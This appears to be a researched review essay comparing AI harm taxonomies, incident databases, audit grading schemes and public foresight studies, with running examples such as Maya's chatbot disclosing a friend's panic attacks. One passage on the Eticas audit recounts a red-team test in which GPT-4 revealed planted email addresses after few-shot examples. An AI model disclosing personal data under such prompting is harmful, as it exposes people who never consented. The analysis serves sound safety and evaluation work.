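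Alpha alone cannot distinguish confusion from a difference in values, since both produce mismatched labels. Telling them apart requires more evidence. Annotators who misread a definition will probably waver if they see the same incident a month later, or change their answer when a colleague explains the wording. Annotators who disagree about satire will probably keep their answers in both cases, and those answers may vary with religion, age or country. The group had some of this evidence, because its software collected comments and drew a diagram of each annotator's choices. The group used the comments and diagrams mainly to find definitions to fix, whereas some other researchers keep the disagreement as information about what people think.

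Consensus is still a reasonable aim for a database, which is of little use if two people file the same event in different places. But the group also wanted a taxonomy that would suit different cultures, and agreement among some two dozen volunteers is weak evidence that it does. If, as Abercrombie and colleagues themselves write, "taxonomies are political projects", then some of the dissent is presumably political too.

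### Separating the people harmed from the people responsible

A list can cover every harm without showing whose interests conflict. Hutiri and colleagues tried to fix this for speech generators, which turn text into speech or make one voice sound like another. They found 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and recorded two sets of people for each.

Affected entities are the people and organisations that suffer harm. They may be the subject of the system, as when someone clones their voice. They may also interact with it, be harmed by it without interacting with it, or be excluded from it. Responsible entities either create a system, by investing in its training, or deploy an existing one. The team also recorded whether responsible entities intended the harm or caused it while pursuing something else, such as profit or entertainment.

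Some people are both affected and responsible. In a wave of "swatting" attacks in the United States, an anonymous service used synthetic voices to report false emergencies and send armed police to schools, hospitals and homes. The officers are affected because the voice deceived them, but they are also responsible because they break down the door. The residents never hear the voice. Maya is in a much milder version of the officers' position, since the chatbot might harm her, but she also told it about Jonas.

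In five of the incidents, voice actors found companies using or selling synthetic copies of their voices. Greg Marston, for example, had signed a contract in 2005 that, without his realising it, allowed unlimited AI use of his recordings. The company wants to use what it paid for, but the actor loses work to a copy of his own voice. Hutiri and colleagues code these cases as coercion, collusion, deception and "data laundering", with "profiteering" as the motive, which is close to how the actors describe them. These labels may well be fair, since hardly anyone in 2005 could have known what they were agreeing to. Still, a company would reply that it has a signed contract, and anyone who applies the labels has already rejected that defence.

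Coding intent raises the same problem. New York's mayor used a synthetic version of his voice to invite residents to local events in languages he does not speak, and some residents felt misled. The team classify this as deployment to harm, intended to sway an election. A resident who had never received an invitation in her own language might have called it a public service, but the framework does not record benefits. In two other incidents, journalists cloned their own voices to show that they could fool bank and government security checks. The team classify these as deployment to harm and fraud, although they acknowledge that nobody was harmed.

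Cases involving dead people are harder to argue about because the person with the most at stake can't speak. A South Korean broadcaster used a clone of the late singer Kim Kwang-seok's voice to perform new songs on a show. Someone also recreated Robin Williams's voice, which dismayed his daughter. Hutiri and colleagues say that the audience may suffer no further harm in such cases, but relatives may suffer real distress. They also count the use of the voice as a violation of the dead person's right to self-determination. Shelby and colleagues define harm as an adverse lived experience, which would exclude this violation and leave only the relatives' distress.

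### Counting 499 incidents

The largest of these studies, by Li and colleagues, combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because it collects cases automatically and defines an incident more broadly. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

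*Existing Risks of Generative AI* records what harm occurred, who suffered it and which "sociotechnical failure modes" led to it, meaning the ways a system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it cause harm. In a conference talk, Li and Bickersteth work through the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The failures are hallucination (the system stating falsehoods as fact) and improper use. The lawyer and his client suffered the harms, which are to reputation and civil liberties. Someone who recorded only the harm to the lawyer might conclude that he got what he deserved and miss the client, who lost a motion.

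The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes and 41 harms, which are grouped into 12 categories. Harms to autonomy were recorded most often, 178 times, including 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 69 concerning copyright or the right to control one's own likeness. The table shows how often the coders recorded seven of the categories, with a failure that often accompanied each.

| Category of harm | Times recorded | Failure often found with it | Typical cases |
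|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Malicious use | Fraudsters imitating company executives |
| Political and economic | 106 | Malicious use | Deepfakes of politicians or groups of voters |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | AI images in place of artists' work; students cheating |
| Psychological | 69 | Malicious use | Sexual images made without the subject's knowledge |
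| Financial and business | 62 | Malicious use | Deepfake scams and extortion |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Problematic data collection | Developers scraping personal data from the internet |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Hallucination | Invented legal cases in court |

Physical harm, with nine occurrences, and environmental harm, with two, were the least common. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, video and audio, while hallucination was prevalent in systems that write text.

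### Harm beyond the end user

Failures in how people used the technology appear in 301 of the 499 incidents (about 60%). Malicious use alone accounts for 198. Yet most of the harm fell on people and groups who had not used the system. All but one case of harm to autonomy affected individuals or organisations other than the end user, and all but one case of political and economic harm affected society at large. Damage to reputation was the only category that tended to affect people who had chosen to interact with the system. When users or developers were harmed, hallucination was the most common cause.

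Li and colleagues see a breakdown of accountability here. People who choose a product for its benefits usually also take on some of its risks, which gives them a reason to be careful and to complain. But someone who uses generative AI to make a fake nude picture of a girl gets what he wanted while the harm falls on her.

Users can therefore report only part of what goes wrong. The boy with the app knows what happened but has reason to keep quiet. The girl may not know that the picture exists or which app produced it, and a feedback button inside the app doesn't help her. A survey of the app's customers might show high satisfaction despite the harm. Asking users works better for invented facts and broken features, which they encounter themselves. Official incident-reporting forms can have the same gap as company surveys. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form focuses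 narrowly on harm to users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of people and groups.

The limit applies to asking people about the systems they use. A survey that asked people what AI had done to them, whoever operated it, could include the girl's case if she had found out, but it would still miss Jonas's because he doesn't know about the note.

Li and colleagues found that most harm fell on people who had not interacted with the system. They contrast this with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI, and note that Hutiri and colleagues also found that most harm from speech generators fell on people who had not interacted with them. That explanation is plausible, because deepfakes are more likely than faulty recommendations to harm someone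 other than the user. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, so the difference could also come from the methods, and the speech study is not fully independent evidence because it drew on some of the same databases.

The coders kept only the two most severe harms per incident, which may also have skewed the result. Severity depended partly on the scale of the stakeholder, and society is larger than any user, so the coders were more likely to drop harms to users. This rule can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it affected only incidents with three or more harms.

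Developers may still be partly to blame for a "use-related" failure. Some websites exist to undress people in photographs, and wherever Li and colleagues could identify the model behind one, it was an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. They code the failure as malicious use, but somebody also designed the website for that purpose. The first version of their paper said that use-related issues "caused" most incidents, while the published abstract says, more cautiously, that most incidents are "associated with" such failures.

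Their remedies include teaching the public about AI, regulating abusive tools and tracking where synthetic material comes from. Teaching would probably help with the 23 cases of improper use, such as the lawyer's, but it would do less about the 198 cases of malicious use, because a fraudster usually knows what the tool can do.

### What the records miss

The main objection to these taxonomies is that the reports in incident databases are a poor sample of what happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with six stages. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

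Small differences at each stage compound into a large one. Suppose a celebrity deepfake has a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and a quieter harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the deepfakes will reach the database, but only 1.6% of the quieter harms. If the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 deepfakes for each quieter harm. These percentages are invented, but the same framework describes the biases as multiplying. Jonas's note would not get past the first stage.

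*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children, says that reporting favours acute events that suit the courts and the media over harms that are slow, private or widely accepted as normal. Maya's growing attachment to her chatbot is all three. Li and colleagues' 499 incidents include only one case of addiction and one of over-reliance, but this doesn't show that either is rare.

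Incident databases also cover some countries and languages more than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents it examined in the AIAAIC repository came from the United States, 6.5% from the United Kingdom and 5.9% from China. The AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

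Trends in reported incidents are no more reliable than the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that reports rise when AI is in the news and fall when its failures become too routine for the press to cover. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. Sidhu and colleagues raise another unsettled question, whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many. Depending on the answer, an app that produces thousands of fake nudes might be counted once or thousands of times.

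Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are probably not representative and that companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development. They also acknowledge that slow harms, such as isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users, which could change how harm is divided between users and everyone else. They still consider incident records an important starting point, and suggest that confidential reporting, such as through a repository that the research organisation MITRE was developing, might make the records more representative.

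This is a good argument for keeping the records, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm can happen, and a few dozen can show how it usually comes about. It is less convincing as a defence of the counts, which were meant to help set priorities. If malicious use were three times as likely as anything else to reach the databases (the real ratio is unknown), its true share of incidents would be about 18% instead of 40%, and it would probably fall behind problematic data collection.

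Taxonomies built from recorded incidents also have difficulty covering harms that have not happened yet. Li and colleagues chose not to predict what today's incidents might lead to because they thought the technology changes too fast. Abercrombie and colleagues also kept to near-term harms, and expect to add new ones as they appear. Tracking near misses could be part of the answer, since a near miss shows what could go wrong before anyone gets hurt, provided someone notices it. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields track near misses systematically, but that AI does not yet have a widely adopted way to do so.

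Hutiri and colleagues accept that their method can record how a harm came about only after it has happened, and they would like models that anticipate harms. In the meantime, they included a category for people excluded from speech generators, even though they had no incidents to put in it, because earlier taxonomies listed such harms and they expected to see them eventually. People with speech impediments, for example, could gain a great deal from a synthetic voice, but if the product doesn't work for them, most will stop using it, and newspapers won't report that.

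## The case for one common list and the case for local ones

Taxonomies put fake nude pictures made with AI under different headings. Li and colleagues treat them as a typical cause of psychological harm. Shelby and colleagues would probably put them under violence by means of technology. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of taxonomies, puts "humiliating or sexual imagery" in the same category as fraud and scams. Each choice has its logic, but the different headings make it hard to compare figures on how often people make such pictures.

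### Why researchers and regulators want a shared list

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, compare this muddle to what psychologists call "jingle jangle fallacies", in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. Conversely, Li and colleagues call invented facts "hallucination", while NIST calls them "confabulation".

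Inconsistent taxonomies make tests hard to compare. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that regulators can't readily compare audits from different providers, and that clients can't tell how much an audit covers. They work for Eticas, an auditing company with its own taxonomy to promote, but the complaint is fair.

It also complicates reporting. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document risks and share that information with the authorities and the companies that use the systems. Both the systems and the law keep changing, and amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a vocabulary of risks that software can read, so that companies can search, update and exchange their records. The paper notes that the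 technical standards meant to explain the Act are late, and that their terms may not fully match the Act's.

Shared categories also make laws easier to compare. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and CSET have sorted more than 1,000 governance documents under common headings, including some for risk. A legislator could use these categories to look for risks that few laws cover.

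These are all arguments for using the same terms, and they hold even when people's values differ. Two governments can agree on what a deepfake is and still disagree about when to ban one.

### How the MIT repository combines other people's lists

The repository began with a search on 4 April 2024 for documents that classify AI risks. The team gathered 17,288 records, including some that experts suggested and some found by following citations. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records to the top. Their conditions for stopping included a run of 50 irrelevant records. This shortcut nearly missed one of four papers that the team already knew to be important, because the software had ranked it several thousand places down. A second model found it almost immediately. After screening, 43 documents qualified.

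The team then copied each category and sub-category of risk into a spreadsheet, with its original wording and page number. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reported 777 risks from those 43 documents. An updated version by Slattery and colleagues had 1,612 risks from 65 documents by spring 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository added nine more documents in December 2025, including Li and colleagues' study of 499 incidents (*Repository Update*, 2025). It now lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

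That figure counts entries in other people's lists, which overlap. The repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues that cover much of the same ground, so one risk can appear three times. The count rose from 777 to 1,725 because researchers published more taxonomies and the team found more of them, so the rise doesn't measure any change in how dangerous AI is.

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing taxonomy that seemed close to what they needed and tried to place the collected risks in it. When some risks didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again until every relevant risk fit. They did this twice because some of the documents classify the causes of risk and others classify the effects.

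To classify causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and ended with three questions. Did a human or an AI system cause the risk (entity)? Was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal (intent)? Did it arise before or after the system's release (timing)? Each question also has an "other" option. If a thief steals the note about Jonas from the chatbot company, the answers are human, intentional and after release. If the chatbot reveals Jonas's secret to a stranger, they are AI, unintentional and after release. Both cases belong under privacy and security, but their different causes suggest different remedies.

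To classify effects, the team started from a 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, partly because researchers cite it often. None of its six areas suited failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, or reckless competition between developers. The revised version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last column shows how many of the 65 documents in the 2025 version covered each domain.

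| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred private information; attacks on AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation | 71% |
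| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

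The best evidence for a combined list is that the average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, so a company that carefully worked through one taxonomy would probably miss most of them. The repository also gives other researchers a common reference. One group has compared it with a taxonomy drawn from Reddit posts, and another has asked experts to rank risks using its categories.

A common list helps much less with conflicts between values. Under toxic content, Slattery and colleagues include material that violates "community norms", such as profanity and inflammatory political speech, without saying which community's norms apply. A strict filter for such content can remove harmless posts in a minority dialect, creating unequal performance, which is a separate entry in the same domain. The list gives developers no guidance on how to balance the two. Slattery and colleagues say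 they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how one risk affects another.

Slattery and colleagues report that the documents attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and suggest that regulators could address the AI risks with technical standards and the human ones with training. These percentages also need care, because they are shares of entries in a spreadsheet. If ten authors each write one line about rogue AI and one author writes a line about careless managers, rogue AI gets ten times the share, however dangerous each risk is.

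Even the claim to a common language still needs testing. A single researcher coded each risk, and nobody has formally checked whether people outside the team would classify a new risk the same way. The published versions also have small inconsistencies of the kind a shared standard is supposed to prevent. The journal article lists cyberattacks as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, reverses the numbers.

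The sources are also concentrated in a few countries. In the 2025 version, 46 of the 65 documents had corresponding authors who worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The team excluded documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources to include them, and excluded taxonomies for a single place or sector because it wanted a general list. These decisions are understandable, but they kept out local taxonomies from the start.

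### Lists taken from laws and company rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on government and company rules instead of research. It compiles risks extracted by hand from eight government frameworks from the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. Its taxonomy has four levels, starting with four broad groups: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. These divide into 16 categories, then 45, and finally 314 specific types of risk.

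Every entry has some authority because a government or a company has already chosen to name it. This helps companies see which rules they might break, and it lets researchers see where company policies differ from national laws, as the paper does in a case study of Chinese companies.

But collecting rules from several places doesn't reconcile them. Suppose one country forbids text that insults its founding leader, while another protects such text as free speech. Both positions might fit under "political content", and grouping them there would make them look closer than they are. The problem grows when the list is used to test models. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, with the same 314 categories. If a benchmark of this kind treated refusal as the safe answer everywhere, the model with the best score would be the one that obeyed every country's restrictions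 at once. Citizens of the freer country might reasonably call that a harm. Reporting results by category and jurisdiction would avoid the problem, but it would mean giving up a single, simple score.

NIST's official list is much shorter. Its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, applies the agency's risk framework to generative AI and names twelve risks, including data privacy and confabulation. A manager could remember twelve headings. Like the framework, the profile leaves the hard choices to each organisation.

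### How a category becomes a grade

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the steps needed to get from a taxonomy heading to a test result. For example, they match the leaking of personal information to entries in seven other frameworks, including the MIT repository, AIR 2024, NIST's profile and the EU AI Act. Auditors can then use the same test as evidence under all seven.

They divide the risk by mechanism, meaning how it comes about. In "disclosure", someone enters personal data during a conversation and the model later reveals it to another person. In "memorization", the model repeats personal data from its training material. For disclosure, they used published results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers gave the model email addresses and then tried to make it reveal them. It never did so when simply asked. After the testers showed it one example of a model disclosing such data,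 it revealed the addresses 51% of the time, and after three examples, 84%.

The company converts each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5. The three results scored 1, 4 and 5. The worst score sets the overall grade, so the model got an E, the lowest. Averaging the rates would have given 45% and hidden both the model's good behaviour under simple questioning and its very poor behaviour under pressure.

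Value judgements enter at this stage. One is the choice to use the worst result instead of the average, which is sensible for a client who fears a determined attacker. Another is the cut-off for the highest severity, which is 60% for disclosure but 30% for memorization. With the 30% cut-off, the middle result would have scored 5 instead of 4. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that disclosure is less serious because the user entered the data and is somewhat aware of the exposure.

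That reasoning works for Maya if the chatbot reveals her own secrets, but not for Jonas, whose panic attacks she described without telling him. He knows no more about the exposure than someone whose details were in the training data, yet the test would apply the more lenient standard to his case. Another auditor could use the same label, test and results and reasonably set a lower cut-off for him.

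Outsiders can argue about this cut-off because Eticas has published it. The company publishes its category names and keeps most of its other severity thresholds private, so clients can see what it tested for but not how it decided what was bad. Using a common list can make those decisions look more objective than they are.

### Looking for agreement in incidents or in ethics

Some researchers want a shared list to contain shared values as well as shared names. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Nanjing University, proposes a "unified value scale" for generative AI, the GVS-Scale. The team collected 1,126 incidents from news reports, existing databases, government disclosures and other sources. Four researchers coded the descriptions line by line and discussed their differences until they agreed. This produced 31 concepts, which they grouped into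 12 categories and then three layers.

The bottom layer contains safety limits that the team considers non-negotiable everywhere, such as not encouraging suicide. The middle layer covers widely shared expectations, such as fairness and honesty. The top layer is for values that vary between cultures and political systems. To check the scale, the team set aside a quarter of the incidents and found that they all fitted the existing categories.

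Separating the disputed values from the rest is a good idea, and better than treating them all as universal, but incidents can't show which layer a value belongs in. A thousand reports of offensive jokes would show that people get offended, but somebody would still have to decide whether avoiding offence is a universal duty or a local custom. Four researchers made that decision here, and they settled their disagreements before the scale existed. The held-out incidents show that the categories are broad enough to hold new cases, but not that people in Lagos or Lima would choose the same boundaries.

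He and colleagues also wanted to avoid starting from fixed assumptions about values, but they first drew up their own taxonomy of risks, based partly on NIST's framework, and used it to decide which incidents to keep. Events outside that taxonomy therefore could not influence the scale.

The problem is clearest when they turn the scale into a test. They wrote 266 test cases, 90 of them for text, and ran the text cases on six language models. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that case. On the top layer, GPT-5.1 averaged 9.24 and Gemini 3 Pro 6.46, though newer models have since replaced both. If values in this layer legitimately differ, a low score might mean that the model was careless or that it held a defensible view the criteria didn't allow for, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

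Human reviewers checked 648 of the scores and changed only 17. This suggests that few scores were obviously wrong, but reviewers who see a score before judging it may be inclined to accept it, and these reviewers applied the same criteria as the model. He and colleagues call the scale a practical framework and say that it is not "a definitive resolution of normative disagreements".

Khan and Prithula look for common ground in moral philosophy. Their taxonomy, HARM66+, has at least 66 harms in 11 categories, from damage to ecosystems to the loss of a job. They checked each category against 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism (which judges acts by their effect on total well-being), rights-based ethics, the ethics of care and environmental ethics. They recorded whether each theory condemns each category of harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions. They found strong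 agreement among the theories on nine categories and moderate agreement on the other two, digital harm and financial or occupational harm.

They also removed each category in turn and asked whether the rest could still express the same moral concerns. They tested the taxonomy on the disasters in 16 major works of science fiction as well.

The finding that the same broad harms are objectionable under very different theories is plausible, and it is useful because it makes the list harder to dismiss as one culture's opinion. The statistics add little to it. The published averages imply three points for a direct objection, two for an indirect objection and one for a conditional objection. The significance test effectively checks whether the average is above zero. Since no pair scored less than one, any mixture of these scores would have passed. The authors also assigned the scores themselves,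 and the 11 theories were chosen by hand, so they are not a random sample.

HARM66+ discusses why people who agree that something is a harm still disagree about how bad it is. Khan and Prithula give the example of clearing a forest. A utilitarian may accept it if the trees can grow back and the benefits are large enough. Someone who believes in a duty to protect nature may reject it even if the trees can grow back. An environmental ethicist will object most strongly if a species dies out, because extinction can't be reversed.

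HARM66+ has an entry for the loss of medical privacy, so all sides can agree on a name for what happened to Jonas. If the company deletes the note before anyone reads it, a utilitarian may think that little harm remains. A defender of rights may answer that the company violated his privacy by storing the note, and that deleting it doesn't undo the wrong. Khan and Prithula explain this disagreement well but don't settle it. They hope to build a scoring system for harm eventually, but anyone who combines the theories into one score will face the same conflict when deciding how much each theory counts.

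### Why a school might need its own list

In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue that general categories are too vague to use until people rework them for a particular setting. They borrow the word "vernacularization" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights. A community that vernacularizes an idea takes it over and reshapes it to suit its own values, whereas in ordinary translation specialists find local words for an idea that stays the same.

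Their main example is education. They start with Weidinger and colleagues' category of misinformation, which covers false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. For schools, they rename it "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and include material that looks correct but "is reflective of reasoning that has been rejected". They say that a pupil may then do badly in a test, fail a class and get into trouble at home, and that pupils may stop trusting their teachers or one another. Teachers may also take the blame for errors the software made, although a general list might not mention teachers at all.

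A local list of harms can change what people test. Suppose an AI tutor solves an equation by dividing both sides by a quantity that might be zero, and still gets the right answer. A general test of factual accuracy would probably mark it correct, but a maths teacher would not, because the pupil has learned a method that will fail on other problems. A category written for schools would include this error because it is based on what schools are meant to teach.

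Kennedy and Vargas Campos suggest that privacy expectations also change in schools, where people accept more supervision and more sharing of sensitive information with parents and pastoral staff than they would elsewhere. If Maya used a school chatbot and it told the school counsellor about Jonas's panic attacks, some teachers would consider this good care, though it would count as a leak under a general list.

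The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. Kennedy and Vargas Campos insist that communities must lead the process, yet they derive their own table from educational theory, present it as "one plausible result", and don't report consulting any pupils or teachers. The wording also suggests this lack of consultation, since few teachers would describe a harm as "trust in formative ideology (pedagogy) is degraded". They also don't compare a school that uses a local list with one that uses a general list, so their work doesn't show how many extra harms a local list would catch.

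Some proponents of local lists acknowledge that making them takes time, money and trained researchers, and that communities that researchers have treated badly in the past may not want to take part. Under-resourced sectors, which these proponents think need local lists most, may be the least able to produce them.

### Shared headings with local entries

One objection to local lists is that nobody could compare the results. Suppose two schools of the same size buy different AI tutors. One school records 40 "accuracy, authenticity and treatment" cases in a term, and the other records 25 "wrong answers". The first tutor looks worse, but if 18 of its 40 cases involved poor reasoning or unfair marking, which the second school didn't count, it gave only 22 wrong answers, three fewer than the second tutor.

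The schools could fix this by keeping their own entries and linking each one to a common heading, such as the MIT category for false or misleading information. Several groups have arrived at versions of this design. Khan and Prithula want the upper levels of HARM66+ to stay stable while users add harms below. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add annexes for particular sectors to a shared core. Golpayegani and colleagues combine a general model of risk with more specific vocabularies. Kennedy and Vargas Campos also say that local lists don't replace general ones, which still have uses in law and policy, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

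Links between the general and local lists can work in both directions. Khan and Prithula describe a university that uses AI to grade essays. The university can start from a local complaint, that students have lost control over decisions about them, and match it to a harm on the general list without changing what the local entry means. It can then check the rest of the general list for harms that might also apply but that nobody there has raised, such as a breach of trust or the lack of a fair appeal.

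A common list of headings with local entries under them works reasonably well for both counting and finding harms. It depends on people attaching similar local entries to the same headings, which is difficult. For example, unfair marking by an AI tutor could belong under discrimination, misinformation or unreliability. If two schools choose different headings, their figures will look reliable but be wrong. Allowing an entry to have several headings would help, as would keeping the original description so that others can check the choice.

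The upper level can't be completely fixed either. Weidinger and colleagues' six areas were among the most respected in the field, but within a few years Slattery and colleagues had to add a seventh. A common list needs a procedure for changing its main headings, and that procedure needs to be open to people outside the universities and companies that write such lists.

Sometimes a local community rejects the category a developer would use for a harm. A developer who finds that a model works badly in an Indigenous language will probably list the harm as unequal performance and collect more data in that language to fix it. The Indigenous groups that Solaiman and colleagues mention would instead list it as inclusion without consent. A combined list can include both harms, but the data collection meant to fix the first causes the second.

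Severity ratings also have to stay at least partly local, because the same number of errors in the same category can deserve different ratings in different settings. Regulators who want to compare products should compare the error counts and look separately at the severity ratings from each setting.

A school that writes its own entries still has to decide whose values they should reflect. A teacher may want the AI tutor to report how long each pupil spends on a task, while the pupils may call that spying. Kennedy and Vargas Campos expect clashes like this and hope that the process will lead communities to reconsider their values. They don't say what the school should do if the pupils and the teacher still disagree afterwards.

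## Asking the public to foresee harms and benefits

The school could begin by asking the pupils how they expect the AI tutor to affect them. Most of the taxonomies described so far came from people who study AI or collect reports about it. Since 2024, several research teams have instead asked the public to imagine how AI might help or harm them, and sometimes to decide whether anyone should build it.

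The main argument for asking the public is that people know their own circumstances. A pupil knows whether she would stop attempting hard problems if the tool reported how long she spent on each one, while her teacher can only guess. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies that use imagined futures, treats lived experience as a form of expertise. But in 19 of the 59 works it covers, researchers wrote the scenarios themselves after observing a community.

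People can also say what they would give up. An expert may be able to estimate how many leaks a shorter chatbot memory would prevent, but only Maya can say whether she would accept a companion that remembers less in return. Answers like hers are easy to dismiss when they are refusals. In *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, Downes and Mines (2026) argue that someone can have rational reasons for doing a task without AI. They object to the common belief that people avoid AI because they fear it or don't understand it, and argue that calling the choice irrational shuts down discussion of the person's reasons.

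Experts have blind spots too. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research showing that inventors of AI systems tend to be too optimistic about them, even when the systems perform badly.

### Stories about life with a chatbot

Kieslich and colleagues asked 135 people in the United States to write fiction, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped 15 who had not written about chatbots, and another 14 withdrew when the team told them that a detector had flagged their stories as machine-written, which left 106 participants.

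Each participant read a short account of what chatbots could do and where they fell short, then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters about a good or bad effect of a chatbot on people or society. They then explained why the effect mattered to them and how it related to the kind of world they wanted. The task took about 45 minutes on average. The team offered an extra two dollars for the best tenth of the stories, which may have encouraged drama, although the instructions also asked for plausibility.

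The researchers read the stories for recurring themes and recorded whether each one described good or bad effects, and whether these fell on individuals or society. One story could count under several headings. Hopes and fears for individuals were fairly balanced, with benefits in 47 stories and harms in 40, but 26 stories described harm to society and only five described a benefit.

The individual benefits included encouragement, companionship and saved time. The harms included lost jobs, weaker critical thinking and less human contact. Although the briefing had warned participants about inaccuracy, bias and privacy, most worried more about what would happen to people who relied on chatbots than about chatbots malfunctioning. This suggests that they were not just repeating the briefing. It also matters for regulation, because making chatbots more accurate would do little to address fears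 that people will stop talking to one another.

Kieslich and colleagues see a conflict between private benefit and public harm. People will want to use chatbots for their own benefit, and it is unclear who will pay to prevent the damage to society. One person turning to a chatbot instead of a friend changes little, but if everyone does it, friends who are used to listening may become harder to find. The counts don't show that the same people hold both views, though, because one writer may have described the private benefit and another the public harm.

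The team also tested whether nine characteristics of the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, including age, income, experience of discrimination and use of chatbots, predicted the kind of story they wrote. Only race had a statistically significant link. White participants described harms in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for everyone else. People who had experienced more discrimination described benefits less often (39% against 51%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Because the team tested nine characteristics on 106 people, even the evidence for race is weak, and they call the whole analysis exploratory.

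Some of the most interesting effects were mentioned only once. One writer thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, another thought they would lower the birth rate, and a third thought they would help people with ADHD. A ranking by frequency would put these effects at the bottom, although they might matter a great deal to a particular group. Kieslich and colleagues suggest following them up with the people concerned, for example in workshops with faith groups or patients.

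The study records conflicts without resolving them. In some stories a lonely character finds comfort in a chatbot, and in others a character becomes isolated because of one. The researchers list both outcomes and leave the question of how common each is to later work.

### What people would lose if nobody built it

Stories about harmful chatbots rarely mention what life would be like without them. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States about this directly, using a survey on Prolific that took about 25 minutes. They aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two adult age groups.

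Participants first read about "Tech-X", a fictional system much like the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge and access to the internet and other devices. (Current systems already have many of these capabilities.) They suggested tasks for both systems, then chose the task they thought AI would change most. The rest of the survey was about that task.

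Participants described the benefits of using AI for a task, the harm if someone misused the AI, and the harm if it worked badly, and rated the size of each. Then they imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task, and described and rated the resulting harms and benefits. At each step they named the groups most affected, which gave them a reason to think about people who would never use the system. Finally, they said whether developers should build the system.

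The table shows the most common themes, with the share of participants who mentioned each.

| | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| If developers build it | Time and effort freed for other things (53%); economic gain (44%) | From misuse: social and psychological effects (35%), economic effects (33%). From failure: economic effects (34%), physical effects (30%) |
| If nobody builds it | Human growth and potential (43%); jobs and economic security (22%) | Limits on human potential (33%); less access to information and resources (26%) |

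A harm taxonomy lists only what could go wrong with a system, so it can make not building the system look harmless. One participant thought that without AI, immigrants would find it harder to get help with translation, but more people would make the effort to learn the local language. Another wanted AI to help plan meals that met their family's dietary needs, but thought that without it they might have to ask for help, which could bring everyone closer together. A list of the AI's harms and benefits would omit these good effects of not having it, because they come from what people do instead.

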